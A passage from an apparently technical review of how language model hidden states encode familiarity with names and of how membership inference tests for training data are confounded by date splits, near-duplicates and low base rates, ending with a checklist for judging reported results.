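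JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the error in rebuilding the hidden state but penalises every non-zero entry, so the autoencoder has to describe each hidden state with only a few entries. Each entry is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is the feature's direction. Suppose three features have the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The autoencoder could describe the hidden state (2.4, 2.8) as 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, with the third feature at zero. Researchers hope each feature will match one interpretable property.

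Ferrando and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. They started from nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs, and read the hidden state at the last token of each name. For each feature, they then computed a separation score:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the sign gives the score for detecting unknown names. A feature might be active for 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, but for 60% of known songs and 50% of unknown ones. It would score 0.75 for players and 0.10 for songs. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, here 0.10, which favours features that work for names in general. They also discarded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

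In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The features that work across all four types are also concentrated in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Such features might only track how predictable each token is, since the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with token probabilities on ordinary web text. The correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But most of these features are active on fewer than 1% of tokens, which limits how large a correlation can be. If token probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature active only on the most predictable 0.6% of tokens would have a correlation of about 0.13. The known-name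 feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067, about half of that. The unknown-name feature had a correlation of zero, although the tokens that activated it tended to have somewhat lower probabilities. Predictability may therefore explain part of the signal, at least for known names.

### Strengthening and suppressing the features

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's answers. They did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state while the model runs:

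x_new = x + α d

Researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers suppressed the unknown-name feature by editing the weights so that no layer could write along its direction. In one example, the unsteered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the known-name feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, strengthening the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all.

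Part of the effect seems to come from attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Some heads carry attributes, such as a player's team, from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more strongly to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. The evidence is again weaker for Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

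Steering of this kind makes very large changes. The values of α were between 400 and 550, which is about twice the length of the hidden state itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the features still matter at the values they take on ordinary questions. They paired questions about known and unknown names, copied the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one, and measured

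share transferred = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals between the two questions

If a model declined 10% of questions about known names and 70% of questions about unknown names, the gap would be 60 percentage points. If copying then raised the 10% to 13%, it would have transferred 3 of those 60 points, or 5% of the gap.

Che and Li reproduced the separation of names and the strong steering effect. But copying natural values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference, and refusals rose only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. A separate refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so their method can detect such effects.

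They also tested difference-of-means directions, and the results depended on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving known names to the position of unknown ones reproduced much of the difference in refusals, but moving unknown names to the position of known ones removed little of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the second move had the stronger effect. Che and Li point out that a weak effect does not rule out a causal role, because several components may carry the same information. This redundancy may also explain why the weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues, which blocked the direction in every layer at once, had such a large effect.

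The distinction matters for methods that change the features, such as the one in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which aims to make a model forget chosen subjects. It matters less for measuring familiarity, because a feature that reliably separates known names from unknown ones can be a good familiarity score even if the model makes little use of it.

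### Famous, obscure and invented names

Invented names can serve as examples of unknown ones, but they may contain unusual letter combinations, so a score that separates them from famous names could reflect spelling rather than familiarity. In experiments on the Polish Bielik models, Brzezinka therefore added a third group, real people and places too obscure for the models to describe. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each domain. Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the question, a few tokens after the name, to reduce the direct effect of an unusual string.

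These are the AUCs for athletes, using the better of the two spread-of-activation measures for each model:

| Bielik model | Famous against obscure real | Obscure real against invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 |

The models know almost nothing about either the obscure or the invented athletes, so a pure measure of familiarity should score about 0.5 in the last column. The actual scores are 0.70 to 0.82, so the activations also reflect something else, such as letter patterns or how plausible a string is as a Polish name. The number of tokens in the name explains little of this, since by itself it gives an AUC of 0.515 for the two smaller models and 0.638 for the two larger ones, which split names into tokens differently.

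Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on what spelling and plausibility could contribute to separating famous from invented names. The true contribution may be smaller, because the models may be slightly familiar with the obscure athletes or their surnames. Even the upper limit is well below the 0.95 to 0.98 that the same measures reach when separating famous from invented athletes.

Comparing famous with obscure names gives stronger evidence of familiarity because none of the names are invented. Famous names could still differ from obscure ones in form, and in the two smaller models token count alone separates them with an AUC of 0.694. In the two larger models, token count has an AUC of 0.518, close to chance, while spread of activation reaches 0.971 and 1.000. The score can therefore separate famous athletes from obscure ones, but it is much less reliable for determining whether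 an unfamiliar athlete exists.

The signal also carries over between kinds of name. Brzezinka trained a probe on one domain and tested it on the others, with average AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The lowest AUC was 0.637, for a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes. The questions about cities began with the Polish for "What is", while those about people began with "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for both, probes trained on writers reached at least 0.999 on cities in every model, so the wording had caused most of the failure in transfer from writers to cities. Probes trained on cities still did less well on writers, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.98, and Brzezinka has no tested explanation.

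### Degrees of familiarity

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) examined the range between famous and obscure names, using 1,440 Polish names in the same four domains. Of these, 1,200 were real, with 120 from each of ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 were invented. Brzezinka tested twelve models from four families. Bielik was designed for Polish, and the PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual models without a Polish focus.

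For each model, Brzezinka trained probes to separate names in the top three bands from invented ones, and compared the probes' scores for real names with those names' page views. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows how well the probe separated real from invented names in the largest model of each family.

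| Family | Models | Probe score and page views | Spread of activation and page views | AUC, real against invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.903 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.859 |

All four families distinguish real from invented names, but only the two with extra Polish training show a clear gradient among the real ones. Model size does not explain the difference, since the correlation for Qwen3 stays near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Better evidence comes from the PLLuM models, where further training on Polish text raised the probe's correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The scores therefore reflect how much of the training data concerned Poland.

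Spelling may account for much of the result in the last column, but not all of it. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name reached an AUC of 0.786, and the probes exceeded this by 0.07 to 0.15. Brzezinka also notes that training the probe on popular names ties its score to popularity by construction. This could raise the correlations, but it applies equally to all twelve models, so it does not explain the gap between families.

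Page views are only a stand-in for how often a name occurs in the training data. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training text, so occurrences can be counted directly. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of this text. They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking.

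The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions, slightly above the 0.755 for page views. Both figures are inflated because the sample includes only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities of each type. Among the least-mentioned entities alone, the correlation with mentions was 0.31 for the model's ranking and 0.10 for page views. The correlations in the Polish study may therefore understate how closely familiarity follows exposure, especially for rare names. Mozafari and colleagues measured stated judgments, not hidden states, but their results support the view that familiarity builds up over all the mentions of a name.

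### Steering refusals in Gemma-4

Among the largest models of the four families, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. To test whether familiarity affects its refusals, Brzezinka built a familiarity direction d at layer 30. It is the difference-of-means direction from obscure and invented athletes to famous ones, scaled to length 1. At every token, the experiment then added

α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

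to the hidden state h, which has 3,840 entries. Dividing by √3840 turns the vector's length into the typical size of one entry, so α = 8 means a push eight times that size. This is about 13% of the length of the hidden state, far less than the pushes in the Gemma 2 experiments.

Pushing the model towards familiarity with α = 8 cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Pushing it away from familiarity with α = −24 raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, and at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they only made the output incoherent.

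The experiment used the same names, 42 per group, to build the direction and to test it. Brzezinka found that a direction built from some of the names separates the others almost as well, with an AUC of 0.800 compared with 0.802. But as with Gemma 2, the direction's strong control over refusals doesn't show that the model normally relies on it, as Brzezinka also notes.

The model's natural refusals also depend on more than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. This difference looks like a policy of caution about biographies.

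### Recognising a name and answering correctly

Recognition appears in much smaller models than accurate recall does. In the Bielik experiments, a probe separated famous from invented athletes with an AUC of 0.991 even in the smallest model. Brzezinka also asked each model about each of the 42 famous athletes five times and counted the athletes for whom all five answers were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard that forgave omissions and cut-off sentences, they were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models typically identified the person correctly but added achievements that never happened.

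The gap between recognizing a name and answering questions about it can be just as wide in a larger model. Qwen3-14B separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.859, but in Brzezinka's test of 240 real names, it gave mostly correct answers for only seven. A likely reason is that a name only has to occur often enough to be recognized, even if the text around it lacks the fact needed for a correct answer. For example, a footballer's name may appear in thousands of match reports that never mention a birthplace.

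Spread of activation, one of the familiarity scores, was poor and inconsistent at separating correct from incorrect answers about famous names. For the 11B Bielik model, its AUC was 0.681, slightly below the 0.701 from a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word of the answer. A probe reached 0.929, but only nine of the 42 athletes were in the incorrect group, and Brzezinka calls the result suggestive. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning worked better for predicting accuracy than for measuring familiarity. Over all 126 athletes, its AUC for predicting the 11B model's errors was 0.872. Ferrando and colleagues likewise needed a different feature for errors. The best one they found for an earlier Gemma chat model separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.732, and it is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information.

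Models also don't always act on the familiarity signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once, although two-thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have reduced refusals, but Gemma-4-12B often declined under the same prompt.

Familiarity is also associated with how stable a model's judgments of true statements are. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 models whether true statements were correct, first on their own and then after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists contained claims from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up words, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

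When the list used made-up words, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the truths about cities it had accepted before, compared with 17% to 27% when the list used fiction. The hidden states changed much less. After Dies and colleagues retrained probes to count the added statements as true, fewer than 2% of the truths about cities were no longer classified as true. The researchers could not check the training data, so they inferred familiarity from where the statements came from, with token probabilities as a rough check. Their experiment varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, so it doesn't show that facts about familiar names are more stable in models.

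### Why a familiar name does not identify a training document

We can't tell from a name's familiarity score alone which documents about it were in the training data. If we ask a model "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" and compute the score from the hidden state at the end of the question, we get the same score whichever article about the footballer we are checking. Computing the score from the article itself may not help, because the hidden state at a name depends only on the text up to that point. If two articles open with the same sentence, the names in it get identical scores, even if the model trained on only one of the articles.

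Comparing two models would help only if a single document noticeably changed the score. Familiarity appears to build up over all mentions, so removing one article about a person with 10,000 mentions would probably change very little. For someone with two or three mentions, each document matters more, but the total may be too small for the model to recognise the name.

A name can also look familiar to a model when its training data included no documents about what the name refers to. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The known-name feature was active for 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Gemma 2 9B. Some titles may match older songs or common phrases, which would explain the activity. These titles would be false positives if the feature were used to test whether the training data included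 documents about the new songs.

The opposite error is likely too. Every real name in the study of 1,440 has an article in the Polish Wikipedia, which Bielik's training data very probably include. Yet for names in the lowest band of page views, the 11B model answered correctly only 6% of the time. If the model did train on those articles, it learned little about these people and places that it can recall.

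Correct answers don't show which document a model learned from either, because the same birthplace or team may appear on hundreds of pages. This also limits how well questioning a model can show whether it was trained on a person's data.

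## What must a test rule out before a high score counts as evidence of membership?

The membership game draws members and non-members from the same population, so the two groups differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. Researchers who study a model after its release can rarely arrange this, because few developers set aside and publish a random sample of their data. Researchers usually take members from a source the model probably trained on, and non-members from later material in the same source. The two groups then differ in ways unrelated to training, so a score can separate them without detecting membership.

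### Benchmarks split by date

WikiMIA, the benchmark used earlier to compare likelihood-based scores, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well blind baselines, which are classifiers that use only the texts and not the model, could separate the two groups. The simplest one extracts every date in a passage and predicts "member" if they all fall before 2023. At an FPR of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, identified 94.7%.

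Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks they examined:

| Benchmark | Metric | Best membership test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
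| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these benchmarks were carefully designed to avoid the problem. In the Gutenberg benchmark, members and non-members are all books first published between 1850 and 1910, and they differ in when Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added them. But the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, and a link that used to end in .htm now ended in .html. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (*SoK*, 2024) cut off the first and last tenth of each book to remove such text, but a bag-of-words classifier still separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.889. The books added later contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

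LAION-MI is a benchmark for membership tests on image generators. Its members are pictures with English captions from LAION, a large web collection, and its non-members are pictures with captions machine-translated into English. Its creators selected pictures so that the two sets of captions were hard to tell apart on average. But the translation program never produces certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption that contains one almost certainly belongs to a member. Das and colleagues beat the best membership test using only short strings of characters from the captions.

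The arXiv benchmarks, which use scientific papers, show why a blind baseline needs the same metric as the membership test. When the non-members all come from the month after the training data ends, classifying papers that cite nothing from 2022 or later as members found 10.6% of members with no false positives. Restricting the members to the month before the cutoff removes most of the difference between the groups, and Meeus and colleagues measured a bag-of-words AUC of only 0.534 on such a split. But papers from the later month were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's paper template, so a few papers can be easy to classify even when the AUC is close to chance.

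A score such as Min-K% can separate a benchmark's members from its non-members without detecting membership. A blind baseline's higher score does not prove this, because the baseline learns from labelled examples and Min-K% does not. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested it directly by replacing the members in WikiMIA with Wikipedia passages that the developers of the Pile had held out of training, and keeping the recent non-members. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of 0.7, about as well as it separates the original groups. When training passages were compared with held-out passages from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

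Recent text contains new names and phrases, so it has less in common with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that only 13.9% of the seven-word runs in recent Wikipedia articles also occur in the Pile's training portion, compared with more than 30% for held-out articles from the same period as the training data. Using the recent articles as non-members raised the AUC of their best test from 0.579 to 0.796 on the largest model. On such benchmarks, the scores measure familiarity with similar material but are graded as if they measured membership.

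Despite these results, the models may still have retained information about individual texts. As Meeus and colleagues point out, even a good membership test cannot beat a blind baseline by much when that baseline is almost perfect. WikiMIA therefore cannot show whether the models retained such information, and a ranking of methods by their WikiMIA scores may only reflect how well each method detects recent text.

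### Random splits and the problem of overlap

Das and colleagues recommend testing models whose developers split the data at random before training. The Pile has such a split, and bag-of-words classifiers reach AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.55 on seven of its parts. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven membership tests on six of those parts, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, and the highest AUC was 0.54.

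A random split leaves the overlap described earlier, in which training has already exposed the model to much of a held-out passage. Removing the most similar non-members seems an obvious remedy, but it creates a new difference between the groups. Duan and colleagues kept only the non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. On biomedical papers, this raised the AUC of the average loss from 0.506 to 0.780. Meeus and colleagues later ran a bag-of-words classifier on passages filtered in this way and got 0.783 without any model. The filter had left mainly unusual papers. (Duan and colleagues had warned that it would shift the distribution.)

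*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) filters the non-members first and then chooses members to match them. It keeps a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token runs occur in the training data of the OLMo 2 models. A search program then selects training texts with matching word frequencies, lengths and, where available, dates. After matching, a bag-of-words classifier does no better than chance on average, with an AUC of 0.50. The best membership tests still average 0.68, but most of that signal comes from sets of curated mathematics problems. The matching does not control for how many near-copies a text has elsewhere in the training data, so part of the signal could still come from similar material. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42, more than twice the difference between 0.68 and chance.

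Another way to get a fair comparison is to generate new sequences and insert a random half of them into the training data. Meeus and colleagues used such sequences made for CroissantLLM, a French-English model. The best test, which compares the model with a reference model, had an AUC of 0.54 for sequences repeated ten times and 0.70 for those repeated a thousand times, while a hidden-state probe stayed near 0.5. The sequences are stranger than ordinary text, which probably makes them easier to detect, so the results are weak evidence of how detectable a typical web page is.

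### Controls for a probe

A hidden state encodes the topic and style of a text, along with anything the model remembers about it. A probe trained to separate two groups uses any difference that helps. The probes for Polish names, for example, learned the wording of the questions. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that a probe's accuracy on a date-split benchmark therefore combines memorisation with distribution shift, and the way the benchmark was built makes the shift large.

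Braun's main requirement is that someone who saw only the texts could not guess better than chance which group each came from if the model had trained on neither group. A random split made before training meets this requirement exactly, while a split within one corpus or a new set of texts written to match the old one meets it approximately. For example, GSM1k is a set of school mathematics problems written to match an earlier public set, GSM8K, in how many people solve each problem, how many steps it takes and how large the answer is.

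A blind baseline is worth running on the same texts even when the split is random. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), which infers membership from records of which parts of a model process each token, does this for twelve splits. It runs four text-only classifiers on each, using single words, word pairs, short strings of characters and simple surface statistics. A baseline result near 0.5 is reassuring, but a probe could still be detecting differences between the texts rather than membership, because hidden states also encode grammar and meaning that these classifiers miss.

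A stronger control is to fit the same kind of probe to a model that never trained on either group. The control model needs its own probe because a direction in one model's hidden-state space usually has no counterpart in another's. If the probe has an AUC of 0.72 on the model under test and 0.70 on the control model, differences between the two groups of texts account for nearly all of the first score. For a fine-tuned model, the version from before fine-tuning is a convenient control. For a pretrained model, the control should be of similar size and quality, because a better model may encode topic and style more clearly.

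Shuffling the labels, as Brzezinka did, checks for overfitting but not for distribution shift. It mixes old and new texts evenly between the two labels, so it cannot show that the original probe was detecting dates.

On benchmark questions, a probe that reads the hidden state after the answer can detect whether the answer is plausible under the model. Groups of questions that differ slightly in difficulty would then look like members and non-members. Braun therefore reads the hidden state before the answer appears.

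Subtracting a baseline also adds uncertainty, because the baseline is an estimate. Braun tested Pythia models and other models with known exposure to test questions, correcting for surface differences between the groups. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after Braun included the uncertainty in the correction. None of the valid tests showed contamination, though they could have missed a weak signal.

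Testing a probe on another source helps show what it has learned. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found that membership tests trained on labelled examples did worse on kinds of text that were not in their training set, which suggests that part of what the tests learned was specific to the source. Success on a second source is convincing only if that source lacks the original confound. For example, a probe that detects the year of writing will transfer well from Wikipedia pages split by date to news articles split by date.

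### Near-duplicates in the training data

The gradient step showed that training on a record also raises the familiarity of its neighbours. A random split does not remove this effect, because a non-member can have a close relative in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured it by varying two things independently, whether the exact record was in the training data and whether its near-duplicates were. This gives four cases:

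| | Near-duplicates absent | Near-duplicates present |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact record absent** | Usual non-member | Familiar non-member |
| **Exact record present** | Usual member | Member with near-duplicates |

Most tests compare only the two cases in the left-hand column. Someone accusing a developer of using a particular article also needs to rule out the case in the top right-hand cell.

Liu and colleagues first studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They chose 48 target pictures and made eight near-duplicates of each by shifting or otherwise transforming it, keeping the same label. They then trained many classifiers, adding or omitting each target at random, and compared its scores using a standardised gap:

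gap = (mean score when trained on − mean score when held out) / typical standard deviation

Without near-duplicates in the training data, the gap was 1.34. Adding near-duplicates reduced it to 0.10, and adding exact copies reduced it to 0.04. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, gaps of 1.34 and 0.10 would give AUCs of about 0.83 and 0.53. The gap shrank because near-duplicates raised a target's score by 5.45 when the target itself was absent from the training data, but by only 3.10 when it was present. Once the classifier had learned the near-duplicates, training on the original as well barely raised its score. Each comparison uses the same picture in both conditions, so distribution shift cannot explain the result.

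Near-duplicates in the training data interfere less with membership tests on language models than on image models. Liu and colleagues took 200 news passages with naturally occurring near-duplicates, such as syndicated copies, and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B 128 times, including the near-duplicates in half of the runs. In those runs, the AUC for detecting the exact passage was still 0.75. To test whether the training task explains the difference from image models, they trained GPT-2 on the same news records in two ways. With related texts present, the AUC was 0.53 when the model learned to classify the records and 1.00 when it learned to predict their tokens. A language model has to learn a particular sequence of words, so a near-duplicate is a less complete substitute for the passage itself.

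The remaining signal doesn't make an ordinary membership test reliable, because the test's threshold is set on the assumption that non-members have no near-duplicates in the training data. Liu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each passage, intended to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. These thresholds flagged 99.7% of non-members that had near-duplicates in the training data. A single threshold for all passages, intended to give a 5% false positive rate, wrongly flagged 88% of non-members with near-duplicates and 1.2% of those without.

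Removing the closest copies did not prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues deleted passages that shared at least 80% of their combined five-token runs and trained again. The single threshold still flagged 92% of non-members that shared 50% to 70% of these runs with a remaining passage. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common raised the false positive rate only to 10%, so shared wording seems to be the main cause of these errors.

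Raising the threshold to allow for near-duplicates cut the false-positive rate to 5%, but it also cut the detection rate for members without near-duplicates from 34% to zero. An investigator who knows the near-duplicates can do better by training comparison models on them. In one experiment with eight near-duplicates per passage, the false-positive rate was 70% when the comparison models were trained on one of the eight, and 6% when they were trained on four. On the open web, it may be impossible to find even half of the near-duplicates.

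These rates come from fine-tuning on a few thousand passages, where each passage affects the model far more than it would among trillions of tokens, so they should not be read as error rates for pretraining. But it is also hard to distinguish a record from its close variants in pretraining data, so a high score is better evidence that a model trained on some version of a text than that it trained on one particular copy. Liu and colleagues detected the presence of near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.98.

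### When members are rare

Even a fair benchmark usually contains equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a positive result look more trustworthy than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 1%, and 1% of the texts someone wants to check are members. Among 10,000 texts, 100 are members and 9,900 are not. The detector flags 30 of the members and 99 of the non-members, so only 30 of its 129 positives, or about 23%, are right. In general,

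share of positives that are right = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of candidates that are members. With equal numbers of each, the same detector would be right 97% of the time. For 95% of its positives to be right when members make up 1% of candidates, it would need an FPR of about 0.016%.

AUC doesn't show what share of a detector's positives are correct. If member and non-member scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with a TPR of 30% at 1% FPR has an AUC of about 0.90, well above any average on the controlled text benchmarks. An AUC of 0.68, the best average on OLMo-Detect, would correspond to a TPR of about 5% at the same FPR. If 1% of the tested inputs were members, fewer than one in twenty of that detector's positives would be correct.

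*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) shows how the ratio of members to non-members in a test set affects an attack's precision, the share of inputs it flags as members that really are members. The same attack on an image classifier had 87% precision when the test set had five members for every non-member, but 21% when it had one member for every five non-members. It wrongly flagged about 64% of non-members in both cases. Guessing "member" every time would have given 83% precision on the first test set.

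A small test set also leaves the FPR uncertain. If 5 of 500 non-members exceed a threshold, the measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over that range, the share of correct positives in the example above could be anywhere from about 12% to 50%. Near-duplicates in the training data can lower that share further. If 5% of the non-members had near-duplicates there and the detector flagged all of these non-members, it would produce 589 false positives instead of 99, and about 5% of its positives would be correct.

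### A checklist for reported results

- **Origin of the groups:** Look for a random split made before training, or sequences inserted at random. Treat a split by date or source as a test of distribution shift until shown otherwise.
- **Blind baseline:** Check that it uses the same texts and the same metric as the membership test, including any strict threshold.
- **Control model:** For a probe, look for the result on a comparable model that trained on neither group, and on a second source without the same confound.
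- **Selection:** Check that the researchers chose the layer, direction and threshold on different records from those they report.
- **Near-duplicates:** Find out whether the non-members include records with close relatives in the training data, and what the FPR is for those records.
- **Error rate in use:** Take the TPR at a low FPR, check how many non-members it rests on, and recompute the share of correct positives for a realistic proportion of members.

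## How well do hidden states identify text a language model was trained on?

A probe for membership needs labelled members and non-members, and outsiders rarely have either when a developer keeps its training data secret. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, solved this by creating their own members. They collected texts the model could not have seen, which either appeared after its release or were newly written by ChatGPT in the style of the test set. They labelled a random half as members and fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the model on that half. On the main benchmarks, the fine-tuning took only two weight updates on 50 or 100 texts.

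Liu and colleagues then ran both halves through the altered copy, took the last token's hidden state at one layer, and trained a logistic probe to tell the halves apart. To test a new text, they ran it through the original model and applied the probe to the resulting hidden state. The two models differ by only two updates, so the direction the probe learned in the copy should still be meaningful in the original.

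Because the labels are random, the probe cannot learn to recognise dates or topics. But the evaluation texts do differ in these ways, because WikiMIA and ArxivMIA (a set of paper abstracts that Liu and colleagues introduced) both separate training text from unseen text by date. The researchers also chose the layer and learning rate using labelled examples from each benchmark, which could favour settings that respond to recent text.

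| Test set | Model | AUC of average loss | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.639 | 0.698 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.630 | 0.681 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.451 | 0.571 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.491 | 0.600 |
| PubMedQA, seen once | Contam-1.4b | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| CommonsenseQA, seen twice | Contam-1.4b | 0.499 | 0.519 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Other researchers trained Contam-1.4b with questions from public tests deliberately mixed into its training data, so it is certain which questions are members. The non-members come from the same tests, so the two groups are unlikely to differ much in date. With about 800 questions in each group, the 95% margin of error on an AUC near 0.5 is about ±0.03. The probe's AUC of 0.519 is therefore compatible with chance, and its 0.540 is only slightly better than chance.

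On ArxivMIA, the loss has an AUC below 0.5, so the later abstracts were slightly easier to predict than the ones in the training data. The probe has a higher AUC there, but this brings little benefit at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 5%, the probe found 11.8% of members on average over the first four rows, compared with 9.0% for the loss. On WikiMIA with Pythia, the probe found 16.7%, slightly fewer than the 17.3% found with the zlib score.

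### Detectors that learn from known members

Most later detectors learn from texts whose membership is already known, instead of planting texts through fine-tuning. One of the first was LUMIA, which Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues presented in 2025. According to Tan, Luan and colleagues, in *Was My Data Used for Training?* (2026), LUMIA trains a separate linear probe on each layer of a pretrained model, using existing datasets, and also works on models that handle both images and text. Using existing datasets avoids the work of fine-tuning, but without random labels, the probes may learn differences in date or style instead of membership.

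Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, count active neurons instead of fitting a direction. Their detector, NA-PDD, starts from 100 known members and 100 known non-members, and treats a neuron inside a layer as active on a text if its output exceeds 1. It then picks out the neurons that are active much more often in one group than in the other:

member neuron: share of members that activate it > 1.5 × share of non-members that activate it

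non-member neuron: the same with the groups exchanged

score(x) = share of member neurons active on x / share of non-member neurons active on x

For example, a neuron that is active on 30% of the members and 15% of the non-members is a member neuron, because 30% is more than 1.5 × 15% = 22.5%. If a new text activates 40% of the member neurons and 25% of the non-member neurons, its score is 40/25 = 1.6. NA-PDD averages these two percentages over the ten layers where member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons.

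On WikiMIA, NA-PDD reached an AUC of 0.758 with Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.698 for the probe, but some of its neurons may simply respond to older or newer topics. On ArxivMIA it scored 0.572 and 0.593, about the same as the probe. To remove the difference in date, Tang and colleagues built a new benchmark from news articles that all appeared in August 2017. They used half of the articles as members and rewrote the other half by machine to make non-members. These are the AUCs for Pythia-2.8B:

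| How they made the non-members | Average loss | Probe | NA-PDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into French and back | 0.552 | 0.653 | 0.924 |
| Replaced 15% of tokens with another model's guesses | 0.757 | 0.813 | 0.988 |
| Had a language model rephrase the article | 0.710 | 0.907 | 0.996 |

The benchmark removes the difference in date between members and non-members, but it adds a difference in authorship because the members are articles as published and the non-members were all rewritten by a program. The rewriting could leave traces, as machine translation did in the LAION-MI captions. Tang and colleagues report no blind baseline that would rule this out.

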